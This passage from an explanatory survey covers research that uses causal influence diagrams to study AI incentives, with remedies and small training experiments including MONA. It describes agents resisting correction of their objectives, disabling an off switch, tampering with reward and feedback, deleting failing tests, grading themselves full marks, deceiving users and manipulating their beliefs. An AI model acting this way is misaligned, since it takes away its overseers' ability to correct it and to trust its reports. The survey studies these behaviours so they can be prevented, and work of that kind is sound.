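where R₃ is the reward at step 3 as the present settings score it. The path goes through a later action, but that action serves a different objective, so it counts as another player's. The agent no longer gains by making its reward function more generous. It gains by keeping the function as it is.

Suppose the honest agent has delivered its diamond, and the user plans to change the settings at step 10 because they no longer want diamonds. After the change, the agent would remove the diamond at step 12. Under the present settings, that would lose the 9 points from steps 12 to 20, so an aware agent would give up as many as 8 points to prevent the correction. The same incentive makes it guard its settings against accidents and intruders.

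An unaware agent plans as if all its later actions will serve the present settings. Everitt and Hutter model it with two diagrams, one of the world and one of what the agent assumes. In the assumed diagram, learning Θ₂ would not help the agent choose A₂, so the information link between them is removed and no path remains from Θ₂ to the reward. The agent expects to gain nothing by blocking the user's correction, because it assumes the diamond will stay where it is either way. It therefore has no incentive to tamper with the settings or to preserve them.

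Everitt and Hutter describe an agent's response to correction in terms adapted from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and others. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to stop the user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep such updates possible, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and to avoid changes that would be hard to reverse if the user objected later. The unaware agent is weakly corrigible but usually not strongly corrigible, and the aware agent is neither.

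Everitt and Hutter give the example of an agent that can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. An unaware agent whose current reward function counts diamonds without limit would start the process even if it knew that the user wanted only a million diamonds and would then try to change that function. It would also walk across the squares that hold its own settings if they were on the shortest route. A designer could add a penalty for such behaviour to the reward function, but Everitt and Hutter leave open whether anyone can specify a penalty that works in complex environments.

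A designer may get one of these versions without choosing it. Everitt and Hutter note that SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of actions from what the agent actually does later, may produce aware agents. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best possible action at every later step, may produce unaware ones.

### Learning the reward from people

An agent that learns its reward function from people's feedback while it works can also get higher reward by influencing that feedback. Its action can change the state, the state affects the feedback D₂ it receives, and the feedback determines how later states are scored (A₁ → S₂ → D₂ → R₂). In the gridworld, an expert and a fool replace the two settings squares. The expert truthfully says which objects the user wants, while the fool approves of everything.

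An appendix works through a smaller case with three time steps and two actions. The user wants diamonds, and the expert says so at the start. Trying to collect a diamond succeeds 25% of the time, while trying to collect a rock always succeeds. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it collects the item named in the latest feedback, and in this version the fool always answers "rock". Trying for a diamond twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on average. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock earns 1, so an ordinary agent asks the fool.

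Scoring plans by the current reward function also helps here, but only if the agent is unaware. An aware agent avoids feedback because it tries to keep its current idea of the reward. If the expert and the fool could both chase it, it would run from both until one caught it, and then only from the other. An unaware agent scores the rock plan by the expert's original answer, which makes the plan worth 0, so it tries for diamonds. But it has no reason to look for the expert either. In the larger grid it wanders until it meets one of the two by chance, so the designer has to ensure that correct feedback is much more likely than incorrect feedback.

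A more radical remedy, which Everitt and Hutter trace to several earlier proposals, is reward learning that the agent cannot influence. The reward depends directly on what the user wants, Θ*, which the agent never observes. The agent treats feedback as evidence about Θ* and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The diagram has no arrow from feedback to reward, so feedback affects reward only through the agent's later actions. This removes the incentive to corrupt feedback but leaves an incentive to make it more informative.

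A Bayesian agent cannot plan to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the user wants rocks. Asking the expert is equally likely to raise that probability to 100% or lower it to 0%, so the average stays at 50%. Asking the fool leaves it at 50%, if the agent knows that the fool always gives the same answer.

Such an agent has an incentive to keep the user able to give feedback and to avoid irreversible steps while it is still uncertain, which meets the conditions for strong corrigibility. This depends on a likelihood function, which specifies how probable each piece of feedback is given the user's wishes and the situation. Because the agent never sees Θ*, it cannot learn this function from data. The designer has to supply it, including for situations in which the agent has manipulated the user. If the function gives the fool as much credibility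 as the expert, the agent may ask both and average the answers. It can also become confident about the wrong goal, and may then resist correction of the likelihood function. Everitt and Hutter suggest making the agent unaware of future changes to that function, so that it does not resist them.

Counterfactual reward learning needs somewhat less from the designer. The agent scores actual events by the feedback it would have received if it had followed a policy already known to be safe. If the safe policy never leaves the half of the grid where the expert stands, the fool's answers never count. An ordinary reward model can use this hypothetical feedback without correcting it, since nobody has tampered with it. The agent still benefits from informative real feedback, which helps it predict the hypothetical feedback, and it accepts correction as long as those predictions respond properly to what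 the user actually says.

### Rewards based on beliefs

None of these changes protects the reward function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the reward function's input covers only the agent's square and the eight around it, and two squares elsewhere let the agent place a fake diamond or a fake rock in that view. Everitt and Hutter compare the fakes to pictures taped in front of a camera. An agent can memorise the way to the goal area, cover its view with fake diamonds and go there to collect reward for them. The incentive to do this is weaker if the agent relies on the same camera, because the agent loses information by blocking it, but giving the reward function its own camera removes that deterrent.

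Hibbard's remedy is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. This removes the arrow from observations to reward, so observations can affect reward only by informing the agent's actions. The agent gets no reward for a diamond it knows is fake. It no longer has an incentive to falsify its observations, but it still has one to make them more informative. Whether the agent resists correction depends on how it treats changes to its reward function, which the designer has to decide separately.

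Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent with belief-based rewards would not gain by deceiving itself, because it compares plans using its present beliefs about what each would cause. If it considers erasing an inconvenient memory, it predicts that its future self will wrongly believe the goal area is full of diamonds, but it scores that future by how many diamonds it now expects to be there. The argument fails for an agent whose reward depends on what it will believe later, so the designer must take care not to build that agent by mistake.

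The argument also treats the whole system as one agent, but the part that searches for good plans can exploit errors in the part that predicts the world, and in practice it often does. Everitt and Hutter consider this less dangerous than the other problems, because plans based on false predictions usually fail.

In practice, the right beliefs are hard to find. An agent's internal representations may be unintelligible to humans and may change as it learns. The reward must depend on the agent's beliefs about real diamonds rather than images of diamonds, and the agent may not clearly separate the two.

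### What the argument needs from the agent and the analyst

Together, the principles suit an agent that plans explicitly. Such an agent needs a model that predicts future states, a reward function that can score those predictions, and a way to distinguish the reward function's settings from everything else. In the gridworld, the designer tells the agent which squares hold those settings.

The analyst has to make the same division when drawing the diagram, and in a real deployment the boundary is partly a matter of choice. Suppose a fixed reward function counts how often users say they are satisfied. Giving users a drug that makes them approve of anything changes the world but not the function, so an agent that judges plans by the present function still gains from it. If the diagram included the user's judgement in the reward process, the same act would count as tampering. The principles remove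 only the paths that the analyst has identified as unwanted.

They also do not prevent reward gaming, as Everitt and Hutter acknowledge. An agent that optimises its current reward function will exploit any mistake in it. Language models can do this without special training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found that the models scored well on the visible reward in text versions of DeepMind's safety gridworlds but poorly on hidden safety objectives.

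Incentives are also an imperfect guide to what training produces, because behaviour depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed as well, as Everitt and Hutter note. A learner can fall well short of the best policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) rewarded agents for relieving simulated needs and gave them a button that reset those needs. Pressing it is input tampering in Everitt and Hutter's terms. The best plan is to press the button once or twice and still complete the task, but in one environment agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

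### What the principles would require in training a language model

Reinforcement learning for language models usually involves no explicit planning of this kind. Training scores what the model has already done, and the model never has to evaluate a reward function on states that have not occurred. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expected most planning algorithms to be easy to convert, but wrote that algorithms without a model of the environment "may pose more of a challenge".

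They built one such version for the gridworld. It learns separately how many rocks and how many diamonds each action will lead to, and the current reward description determines which of the two numbers it maximises. This works because the designer knows the reward's two components in advance. A chatbot's reward model is a large neural network that cannot be split into a short list of things to count.

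A developer can still apply the idea to the scoring. Suppose a model has to repair a program, and its reward is the share of tests that the program passes. If training runs whatever test files are in the folder at the end, the model can earn full reward by deleting the tests that fail. Running a saved copy of the original tests removes the arrow from the model's edits to the scoring rule, but only if the model can't reach the copy. If it altered the copy and received the reward, training would reinforce the tampering, whereas an agent that judged plans by its present reward function would have seen no benefit in trying. The developer therefore still relies on isolation, which Everitt and Hutter did not expect to be enough.

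The choice between aware and unaware agents is also harder to implement in a language model. In a planning agent, it takes a few lines of code. A language model's expectations about later training come from what it has learned, and standard training has no setting that makes the model ignore them.

To make reward learning uninfluenceable, the developer would need a likelihood function for human raters that gives the probability of a rater preferring a good answer and the probability of preferring one that is merely persuasive or flattering. An ordinary reward model takes comparisons at face value, as the agent in the appendix does with the fool. Freezing the reward model during a training run stops the answers of the model being trained from affecting how it is scored in that run. The answers can affect later scoring when raters compare them and the developer retrains the reward model on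 the raters' choices.

Self-grading is the clearest case of a model controlling its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) shows that if an agent can tamper in a way that always yields the maximum reward of 1, and honest work yields at most r, which is below 1, then tampering at any step is better by at least 1 − r, however much the agent discounts the future. A model that receives its own grade as reward meets this condition, since it can always award itself full marks. Cutting the link between grade and reward removed this incentive, but the model remained overconfident, with its grades for summaries exceeding measured accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the link was in place.

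Belief-based rewards would require the developer to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which a probe, a small predictor trained on a network's activations, sets part of the reward when a model corrects or retracts something. Everitt and Hutter's distinction between present and future beliefs matters here. If the probe reads the network being trained, training can raise the reward by changing what the probe detects without improving the answers. Reading a frozen copy would come closer to scoring by present beliefs, although the model could still learn to write answers that mislead the copy.

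Everitt and Hutter list further assumptions that may fail for advanced systems. They assume a clear boundary through which the agent acts and observes, which is doubtful for an agent that improves itself or copies itself across machines. They also assume that time passes in fixed steps that the agent cannot affect. An agent that could speed up the steps while its reward was high would gain without changing the reward function or its inputs. Good incentives also don't help if corrupted data makes the user's true wishes impossible to identify. They describe the principles as a starting point, and say an important next step is to turn them into practical, scalable algorithms and test those where tampering is possible.

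## User manipulation and deception analysed with diagrams

In a causal influence diagram, reward tampering and user manipulation both appear as a path from the system's action to its reward through something that the designer wants the system to leave alone. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a training objective that gives no credit for effects along such a path. Farquhar was at the University of Oxford and DeepMind, Carey at Oxford, and Everitt at DeepMind.

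"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" uses the term "delicate state" for any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and that deliberate action can easily damage. A user's political beliefs are one example. Few designers would want to list the beliefs a recommender should be rewarded for producing, and a system that gains by changing beliefs could do harm. Another example is an asset's price, which the law may forbid a trader to move on purpose.

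### Holding the delicate state at a baseline

Let Z be the delicate state and a the action under consideration. As in the definition of an instrumental control incentive, Z(a) is the value Z would take after that action. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises

E[U(a, Z(a))],

where U is the total reward if the agent takes a and then follows its current policy. A path-specific objective replaces this with

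E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where ā is a default action chosen by the designer. The action still gets credit for its other effects, but the calculation uses the delicate state that the default action would have produced. No path then leads from the action through Z to the reward used in training, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. In the real world, Z can still change.

The designer also needs an estimate of Z(ā). Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, applying a rule for how Z usually develops, or freezing Z at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. Two earlier remedies are versions of this objective with Z frozen: rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions, and having the agent judge plans by its current reward function.

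In a toy problem, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state, which the designer freezes at its present value. The scores in the last column of the table include a penalty of 11 for pushing, which none of the agents had in training.

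| Agent | What it does | Average reward | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Adapts if it pushes the person by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent gains nothing by pushing the person, because its calculation keeps them on the path. It still responds to the person's actual position, so if they are already in the river, the frozen value is "river" and the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for pushing would also have worked here, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody can write such a penalty.

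Their second test used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020. Neural networks choose among ten types of article for ten types of user over 2,000 steps. Each click gives a reward of 1 and makes users of that type more likely to return, and users grow more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst, which favours networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

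Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but loyalty as acceptable to influence, since a recommender can earn it through good service. They then scored the networks as if preferences had followed a baseline, and used those scores to decide which networks survived. Over 100 random seeds, all three kinds of baseline reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the simulated policy reduced it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy fell only a little, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier remedy, which moves the networks to different users at every step, slowed the drift at first but eventually produced more drift.

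The method here was derived directly from the diagram. But the simulated users respond according to a formula the experimenters wrote, so the result confirms the mechanism without showing how real people would react.

### Changing users by accident

Users in the simulation always became more interested in what they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the system recommended articles at random. The drift was faster when the recommendations were accurate, because accurate systems show the same topics more often. Removing the incentive therefore reduced the drift but could not stop it.

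For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, stability. A state is stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state that can still be manipulated to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. One counterexample can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no way to prove that it is stable.

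A side effect that always goes in the same direction is worse than random drift. The redesigned recommender had this kind of side effect, since it made moderate users extreme only because they liked the provocative post better. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an early version of the group's work on incentives, warned that an incentive to control one variable might systematically lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another.

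Outside a simulation, nobody can observe what a user would have clicked if their beliefs had stayed at the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues note that for effects over more than one time step, no experiment can identify the objective without further assumptions. A recommendation can change what a user reads next, which affects both later clicks and later beliefs, and an experimenter cannot both show a recommendation to a user and withhold it from them. The designer also has to observe beliefs, at least in part, and decide which variables belong in the graph.

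Choosing a baseline also involves value judgements. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how a user would develop "naturally", without a recommender. The baseline could be random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. If users would have become more polarised without the system, the baseline includes that polarisation. None of the four researchers worked at a frontier developer; they were at UC Berkeley, Mila and the Université de Montréal, and the University of Cambridge.

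*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), by five researchers at Berkeley, shows that always using a person's initial preferences causes a different problem. In its example, a system can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 beforehand, but would rate it at +100 once he believed them. If the reward follows his current view, exposing him increases the total reward in any run longer than two steps. Using his initial view prevents this if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a believer, the policy with the highest reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, which locks in his beliefs. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each one either led to influence that the person might not want or was so cautious that in many settings the system could only do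 nothing.

### What an agent intends

An incentive is a property of the task, and a trained system may not act on it. Researchers often avoid the word "intention" by writing that a system behaves as if it were pursuing an incentive. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and three colleagues called that phrase too vague and defined intention with the same causal models. Four of the five were at Imperial College London, and the fifth, Everitt, was at Google DeepMind.

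On their definition, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting. The test is to imagine that the outcome will happen anyway and ask whether some other policy would then be at least as good. If π is the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and Y a set of outcomes, the condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would be under π].

No set of outcomes smaller than Y may satisfy the condition, or irrelevant side effects could be added to Y and count as intended. The definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is intended.

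In their first example, a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys someone else's car. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the garage is worth 60 to him, the insurance pays 100, and he doesn't care about the car. He then gains 40 by starting the fire and 0 by doing nothing. If he were certain to get the insurance money anyway, he would gain more by leaving the garage alone (100) than by burning it (40), so he intends to collect the insurance. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still gain more by burning the garage (40) than by leaving it alone (0), so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

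Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, a directed path from the decision through the outcome to a utility node. The concepts differ because intention depends on the policy an agent actually follows, whereas an incentive concerns optimal policies. Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs. In one of their examples, a man on his way to kill his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He does not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he doesn't know the pedestrian is his uncle.

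The definition alone does not separate good service from manipulation. In Ward and colleagues' recommender example, a user prefers either comedy or drama, and the system earns a reward of 1 if the user watches. The system can always match the user's preference or always show addictive content, and both policies earn the full reward. Under both, the system intends the user to watch. Ward and colleagues call only the second policy manipulative, which requires a further judgement about how the system gets the user to watch.

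### Testing intention from behaviour

Because a model's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, in which a tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that this version matches the original if the system adapts optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when that strictly increases its utility.

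They first applied it to published results on agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places changed their route, so by the same test they had intended to get the coin.

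The language-model tests used OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", which also counts as intended under the definition.

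A final case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the new wording may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

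An analyst can fix one variable in a diagram and leave everything else alone, but adding a sentence to a prompt changes both the situation it describes and the cues the model responds to. A changed answer is therefore weaker evidence of intention than the theorem suggests. The paper prints individual exchanges, not rates over many runs. Ward and colleagues also say it is unclear how far language models meet the theorem's conditions. Still, the exercise shows that outsiders can apply the definition to any developer's finished model.

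### Deception

The definition of deception builds on intention. It comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli of Imperial College London and Everitt of Google DeepMind. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adapt it for a proposed set of rules on deception research. All three are at the University of Idaho. As they summarise it, one agent deceives another about a statement if

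1. it intentionally causes the other's decision,
2. the other believes the statement, and the statement is false, and
3. it does not itself believe the statement.

"Believes" here describes behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would act differently if it had observed that the statement was false. If it would act the same way in both cases, nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it believes the statement.

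Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a watch is waterproof when it isn't, and the customer buys it and swims with it on. If the chatbot would not have made the claim had the sale been certain, it made the claim to get the sale. To test what the chatbot itself believes, the shop could ask it to list watches for swimmers. If it leaves this watch out, it does not act as though the watch were waterproof, and all three conditions for deception hold. If it includes the watch, it was mistaken and did not deceive the customer. An agent can also meet the conditions without making a false statement, by leaving something out or by saying something true but misleading.

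*AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. This is easier to measure than intention, but a chatbot's honest mistakes could count as deception if they regularly increased sales. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires more than behaviour. It asks for evidence that the deceiver privately keeps an accurate picture of the facts, and urges caution with words like "deception" where experiments have not shown this.

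Shkolnikov (2026), an independent researcher, illustrates the danger of judging by outputs in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He describes a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs, it makes the trade and denies it, although nothing in the machine favours concealment. Under the causal definition, the machine correctly counts as having no intention to deceive, because the second coin would land the same way whatever the listener was going to do. A researcher who read a single transcript, and never compared what the machine would say if the listener were going to act differently, would miss this lack of intention.

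For language models, Shkolnikov suggests looking at the scores a model gives to possible answers before it picks one. A model that has traded on inside information gains by denying it, while a model that hasn't traded gains nothing by falsely confessing. If the model favours the false denial but not the false confession, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone affects its answer. In experiments on two families of open-weight models, he found apparently deceptive behaviour without the mechanism it seemed to imply. Other tests gave direct evidence that what the recipient knew could change a model's preference for a deceptive answer. Even this would not show that the model came up with the strategy itself, since the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

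### Whether an incentive is the right test of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They accept instrumental control incentives as a way to make the first axis precise, but argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never act on an incentive because it has too little data or training. A language model can also learn manipulative phrases by imitating text from the internet, whether or not its reward favours them. A diagram that shows only the reward would not show this source of manipulation.

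A test based on incentives can also be too broad. A program that chooses maths exercises to improve students' results has an incentive to change what they believe about maths, and would be useless without that incentive. Its diagram contains the same kind of path as the diagram of a recommender that radicalises its users, so the designer can't tell from the diagram which influence is acceptable and has to decide that separately.

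They also doubt that analysts can always draw the right graph. The system may not separate a person's beliefs from their preferences as the graph's nodes do. If it represents people differently, its plans may influence someone's mind without looking like plans to do so. They noted in 2023 that no work had yet applied causal influence diagrams to language models. Still, they expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn, and consider changing those incentives a useful way to prevent it. On this view, the diagrams are better suited to designing a system than to judging whether a particular conversation was manipulative.

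In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), the philosopher Michael Klenk objects to tests for manipulation based on intention. Software that tries many page designs and keeps the one that sells most may choose a design that makes it tiring to cancel a subscription, although nobody intended to trick anyone. Klenk instead calls influence manipulative if it aims to be effective and is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. He also criticises a 2021 definition by Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, which counts trickery, pressure and bypassing someone's rationality as separate forms of manipulation. He thinks such a list hides what the forms have in common and makes it unclear what a designer should prevent.

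The influence of a recommender trained with a path-specific objective could still be manipulative by Klenk's criterion. The objective doesn't reward changing users' opinions, but the recommender still picks whatever earns clicks and isn't rewarded for giving users good reasons for their choices. Cutting a path cannot add that reward, so a designer would have to add it separately to meet the criterion.

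### Why feedback may not produce honesty

A system can also give false answers without trying to influence anyone. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) uses diagrams to study how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, even about facts its developers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem informally in 2021. Friedl is at the London School of Economics, and Ward and Rapoport are independent. The paper lists no affiliation for its other two authors, Everitt and Richens, who were at Google DeepMind in 2023.

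One example is a system that answers questions about the weather. Sunshine (Y) affects several measurements that both the system and its developers can see, but nobody records the sunshine itself. The reward can depend only on what the developers observe, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the utility node. The developers can directly check an answer about temperature, but not one about sunshine.

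An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own causal model. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can give an honest but untruthful decision. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is sufficiently capable and its observations are enough to identify the right answer, its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. This might suggest that rewarding correct answers is enough.

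The difficulty is what the agent does in new situations. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an agent learns to predict the labels. One possible agent reports whether the code is correct. Another, which the paper calls an evaluation simulator, reports what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer labels all the training code correctly, both agents give the same answers in training and earn the same reward. They differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the honest agent reports as faulty and the simulator reports as correct.

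The first of two main theorems applies when the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. The simulator then earns more than the honest agent, and every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is a simulator. Random mistakes do not necessarily have this effect, because an agent cannot learn to predict them.

The second is the impossibility theorem, which assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the simulator. The proof relies on the ambiguity in the code example. Rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator lead to the same best policies in every training situation, so selecting on performance alone cannot favour one over the other.

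The setting is favourable to the developers. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, the agent makes no errors about what it directly observes, and every question clearly asks for the value of one variable. The first theorem and the result on capable agents hold for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility node in which the best policy depends on the state of the world and the decision does not affect other variables that influence the reward. This last condition excludes an agent that earns approval by changing its evaluator's mind, so the dishonesty here does not come from manipulation.

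The impossibility theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but doesn't establish how likely dishonesty is. A real training algorithm may favour some of the equally successful agents over others, perhaps because they are simpler to learn. The theorem would not apply if the algorithm reliably favoured honest agents, but the paper gives no reason to expect this.

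Developers could also use feedback from interpretability methods, which try to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. Friedl and colleagues mention this option, but they propose no solution and report no experiments. The theorem would not apply to an evaluator that never made a mistake in any situation. Better instruments can let people observe more facts directly, as when a telescope let an astronomer see Neptune after others had inferred its position, but Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be observable this way.

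## Training experiments that tested the incentive arguments

Besides the simulated recommender, researchers have trained other systems to test incentive arguments. Starting in 2020, DeepMind researchers ran similar tests on small agents in games and toy problems. In 2025 a larger project, MONA, applied a diagram-based argument to training a language model.

### Small agents, 2020–2021

Most simulators deliver reward through a channel that the agent cannot touch, which makes tampering impossible. For *REALab* (2020), Kumar, Uesato and colleagues built a 3D world without such a channel. The agent's task is to collect apples. The distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry, represents its feedback. The experimenters keep a separate, true score.

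An agent trained on reward went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent that imitated a good player left the blocks alone. A myopic agent, which maximised an adviser's rating of each action separately, mostly collected apples but grabbed a block whenever one was within reach.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tried to remove this remaining incentive. Their agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for approval of the other. If the action it carries out moves a block, the inflated score goes to an unrelated action. The inflation therefore favours no action on average, provided tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about.

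| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic, with approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Myopic, with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on reward that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

These results are averages over only two training runs, and a network trained on the true score stood in for a well-informed human adviser. Still, the differences are large. Myopic training on approval removed most of the tampering, and decoupling reduced it to the level of an agent that gained nothing by tampering. The penalty failed because the agent learned to tamper in ways the detector missed.

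Everitt co-authored both papers, but neither derived its agents from a diagram. Uesato and colleagues analysed the learning algorithm directly, because it can be hard to tell what an algorithm optimises from its code. In a variant of their method, leaving out a correction to the size of the updates raised tampering from 12% to 19% of episodes, although the feedback was the same.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, used causal influence diagrams to study agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. For each learning algorithm, they worked out what it optimises, drew the matching diagram and checked it for two incentives: to steer towards situations with less supervision, and to adjust the policy so that it does not trigger an override.

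In the main test, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent chooses the real task, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent receives a reward of −3.

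| Algorithm | Incentives in its diagram | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Neither | Chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and was caught |
| Sarsa, learning from the actions actually carried out | Less supervision | Chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there |
| Evolution strategies, which favour the policies that score best | Both | Was honest in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality |

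All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended this way. A second version of Sarsa, which learns from the actions its policy would have chosen, has the same diagram as Q-learning and behaved like it. In another environment, the Q-learning agent left an off switch alone, while the Sarsa agent in the table disabled it. This fits Everitt and Hutter's suggestion that Q-learning may produce agents that are unaware of future interference. A diagram of only the environment and reward would have predicted that every algorithm would behave like evolution strategies, so the analyst also has to know how the agent learns.

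### MONA's training objective

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, combined myopic training with approval for language models. All seven authors were at Google DeepMind. They released the paper in January 2025 and published it in the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high return through two or more steps that would not have produced it separately. For example, a model that writes the tests for its own code can write easy tests and then poor code that passes them. Someone who checks each step might find nothing wrong, because the tests are correct and the code passes.

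Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise

E[r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …],

the expected return from that step onwards. Training therefore reinforces an early step that makes later rewards easier to get, whether or not anyone wanted that step. Myopic training keeps only r_i, which removes this effect but also removes the main reason to prepare for later steps. MONA makes up for this with a second reward, so that the agent maximises

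rᴵ_i + rᴬ_i.

The instantaneous reward rᴵ is the reward that the environment already provides for the step. The approval reward rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer could be a person, a reward model or another language model, and could take as long as necessary to decide, but must not use what happened after the action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer gives thorough tests a reward of 0.8 and easy tests 0.7, and that the resulting code passes 70% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. If both steps count equally, ordinary training favors easy tests, because their total reward is 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, compared with 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 for thorough tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the overseer's reward for the tests, so it favors thorough tests. It would favor easy tests if the overseer gave them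 0.9.

A developer that trains a chatbot on ratings of single answers is already doing something close to training each step only on its own score. The difference from ordinary training is greater for agents that work through many steps, where reward for the final result normally reinforces everything that led up to it. Scoring each step does not by itself prevent multi-step reward hacking, because ordinary training can still credit early steps with later scores. In the language-model experiments, the two training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether later scores affected the training of earlier steps.

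### The diagrams and the theorem

Farquhar and colleagues draw one diagram for ordinary training and one for MONA. In both, s_i is the state that action a_i leads to, and each state affects the next. In the diagram for ordinary training, every reward from step i onwards is a utility node for a_i, so for every later step j there is a path

a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j.

In the MONA diagram, the only utility nodes for a_i are the two rewards for its own step. The paths that lead to them are

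a_i → s_i → rᴵ_i
a_i → s_i → rᴬ_i.

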